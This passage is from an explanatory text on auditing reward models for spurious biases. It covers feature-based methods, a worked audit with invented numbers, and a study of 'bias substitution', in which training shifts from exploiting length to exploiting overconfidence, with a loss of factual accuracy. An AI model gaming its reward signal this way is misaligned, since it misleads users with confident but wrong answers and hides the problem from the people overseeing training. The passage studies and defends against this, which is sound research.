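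The researchers also compared the features with the reasons Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features. The figure was 33.3% for four random inactive features, so the model's standard for a match was fairly loose, but the difference is still large. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

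The autoencoder seems to have contributed more than the embeddings alone. On average, 19.6 of its 32 features had descriptions that passed the test, compared with 12.7 of 32 individual embedding dimensions and 4.9 of 32 principal components. Two autoencoders trained on HH from different starting points also produced similar features, which is encouraging because the larger dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues studied could vary a lot. However, the evidence for this stability is mainly matched descriptions.

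### Letting a language model name the attributes

In Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method without an autoencoder, a language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups and ranks these principles. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten attributes from each method on each of five datasets. In regressions that controlled for length, 43 of the 50 sparse features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were broader, and on LMArena they did not capture the votes for unsafe responses or the preference for Markdown. In a regression with both lists, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each list contained information that the other lacked.

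*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to propose attributes, but selected them differently. GPT-4o compared each text with five others from the dataset and proposed five attributes that set that text apart. The researchers grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group, and had GPT-4o mark which texts had each attribute. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than 5% of texts.

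They then gave a smaller language model the list of attributes that were true of a text and measured its perplexity on that text, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They selected attributes one at a time, each time adding the one that lowered the average perplexity most. On collections of encyclopedia entries, news articles and product reviews with known categories, this recovered the categories better than asking GPT-4o for a list. In a case study on preferences, models built on the selected attributes did at least as well as those built on attributes chosen by experts.

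This selection doesn't use the annotators' choices, so it favors attributes that describe the texts well, whether or not they affect preferences. That could be a drawback in an audit. For example, knowing that a long response contains "Hope this helps!" barely makes the rest of the text easier to predict, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the phrase raised the reward by about 0.9. An auditor could keep the proposal step but select attributes by their effect on the score.

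### An example audit

This example shows how the steps fit together. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose an auditor uses attribution patching to shortlist 300 features from a dictionary of 32,000. The auditor ablates each one on a sample of pairs and tests whether the reward gap changes in a consistent direction, at the 5% significance level. If none of the features had a consistent effect, about 300 × 0.05 = 15 would still pass. If 40 pass, roughly a third of them could be false alarms, so the auditor repeats the test on new pairs, which should leave about 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 false alarms. The auditor then reads the texts for the remaining features and sets aside those that ought to affect the score.

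One remaining feature is active on closing offers such as "Let me know if you have any other questions." The auditor takes 200 new responses and has a program add this sentence to a copy of each, so nothing else changes. By the auditor's standard, the sentence doesn't make an answer better. The reward model prefers the version with the sentence in 136 pairs, or 68%. The 95% confidence interval is

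0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200) = 0.68 ± 0.065

or about 61.5% to 74.5%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many pairs.

Although the average reward gap is large, at 1.5, the sentence fails to raise the score in almost a third of pairs, so its effect must vary a lot. The auditor should therefore look at each topic separately, since the triple spaces had opposite effects on different topics.

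Ablating the feature in both versions reduces the average gap from 1.5 to 0.6, so the feature accounts for 0.9 points, or 60%, of the effect. As a control, the auditor ablates random features that are about equally active, which should change the gap much less.

To investigate the remaining 0.6, the auditor adds a neutral sentence of the same length instead of the offer. If that raises the score by 0.5, most of the remainder probably comes from a preference for length. If it has no effect, the dictionary may have split closing offers between several features, or the autoencoder may have missed part of the signal.

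### When features and scores disagree

In this example the internal and behavioral evidence agree, but they often may not. The table gives the most likely interpretations of each combination.

| | Contrast pairs show an effect | Contrast pairs show no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Found internally** | A well-supported bias, with a target for repair | A wrong label, effects that cancel out, too few pairs, or an attribute that the model represents but doesn't reward |
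| **Not found internally** | A real bias with an unknown cause | No evidence of a bias on these prompts |

The developer should use the reward model's scores to judge whether a bias exists, because training uses only the scores. If clean contrast pairs show a consistent effect but no matching feature is found, that is a reason to doubt the dictionary rather than the bias. The developer can still repair the reward model without knowing the cause, by training it on new pairs.

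If a feature has no matching effect on the scores, the auditor should investigate further before dropping it. The test may have missed a real effect, since with 200 pairs, a true win rate of 55% would give a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. The auditor may also have tested the wrong attribute, which could easily happen with the Markdown feature because its automatic label described programming.

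When neither method finds anything, the conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. An auditor can estimate this by planting a few biases of similar size in a copy of the reward model and checking how many the same procedure finds.

### Auditing again after a repair

A repaired reward model needs a new audit, because removing one bias can lead training to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not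 change.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original Llama model, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization shifting from length to confidence. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning. Under either explanation, an auditor who measured only length would have concluded that the repair worked.

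The researchers classify repairs by what happens to the trained assistant's responses:

| True quality | No other spurious attribute changes | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that an audit on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish these outcomes. The theorem assumes that training finds the best compromise between a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The trained assistant's probability of giving response y to prompt x is then proportional to

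p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and β determines how strongly training keeps the assistant close to it. An invented example with three possible responses to a prompt shows why the starting model matters:

| Response | Original score | Repaired score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Short and careful | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 2 | 2 | 0 |

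Two starting models both write the long response 80% of the time. In the other 20%, model A writes the short careful response and model B writes the overconfident one. With β = 1, training on the original scores makes both write the long response 92% of the time. Training on the repaired scores instead reduces this to 60%. The repair raises model A's average quality from 2.08 to 2.40 but lowers model B's from 1.83 to 1.19.

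An audit on a fixed set of responses doesn't involve the starting model, so it gives the same results in both cases. It could show that the repaired scores fail to separate the two short responses, but not whether the model will learn to exploit this during training.

The theorem covers every statistic of the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the starting model, with the same audit data, reward model, repair and β. Any benchmark computed from the audit data therefore gives the same result in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every response. But training produces a different outcome in each case: a successful repair, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection.

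The theorem applies to single-turn conversations and reward models that return a single number. It also requires that no listed attribute be an exact combination of the others. The proof uses a simplified setting with linear rewards and normally distributed attributes, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The proof also assumes that the audit data stay the same when the starting model changes, which would not hold if auditors sampled their responses from that model.

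According to a companion theorem, auditors can tell the outcomes apart if they also have responses from assistants trained on the original and the repaired scores. The researchers define the outcomes by the average quality and attributes of those responses, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Auditors also need to know the true quality and which attributes are spurious. In practice, they have to approximate quality with measures such as factual accuracy.

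Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, using at least two starting models from different families. Auditors should measure at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses. They should also report whether the repair changed the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

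None of the 30 published repair methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has enough reported evidence to establish a successful repair by this standard. *BiasReducer* comes fairly close. It used edited scores for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, with two starting models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses. Unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy fell, while quality stayed about the same. The ratings did not cover confidence, the attribute that changed in the length experiment.

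In the invented audit, a developer who removed the feature for closing offers would generate responses with the original and repaired scores and compare their length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy. A good result would rule out substitution only among these four attributes. To look for other substitutes, the auditor could give both sets of responses to a language model and ask how they differ, or train a small autoencoder on the differences, as Movva and colleagues did with preference pairs.
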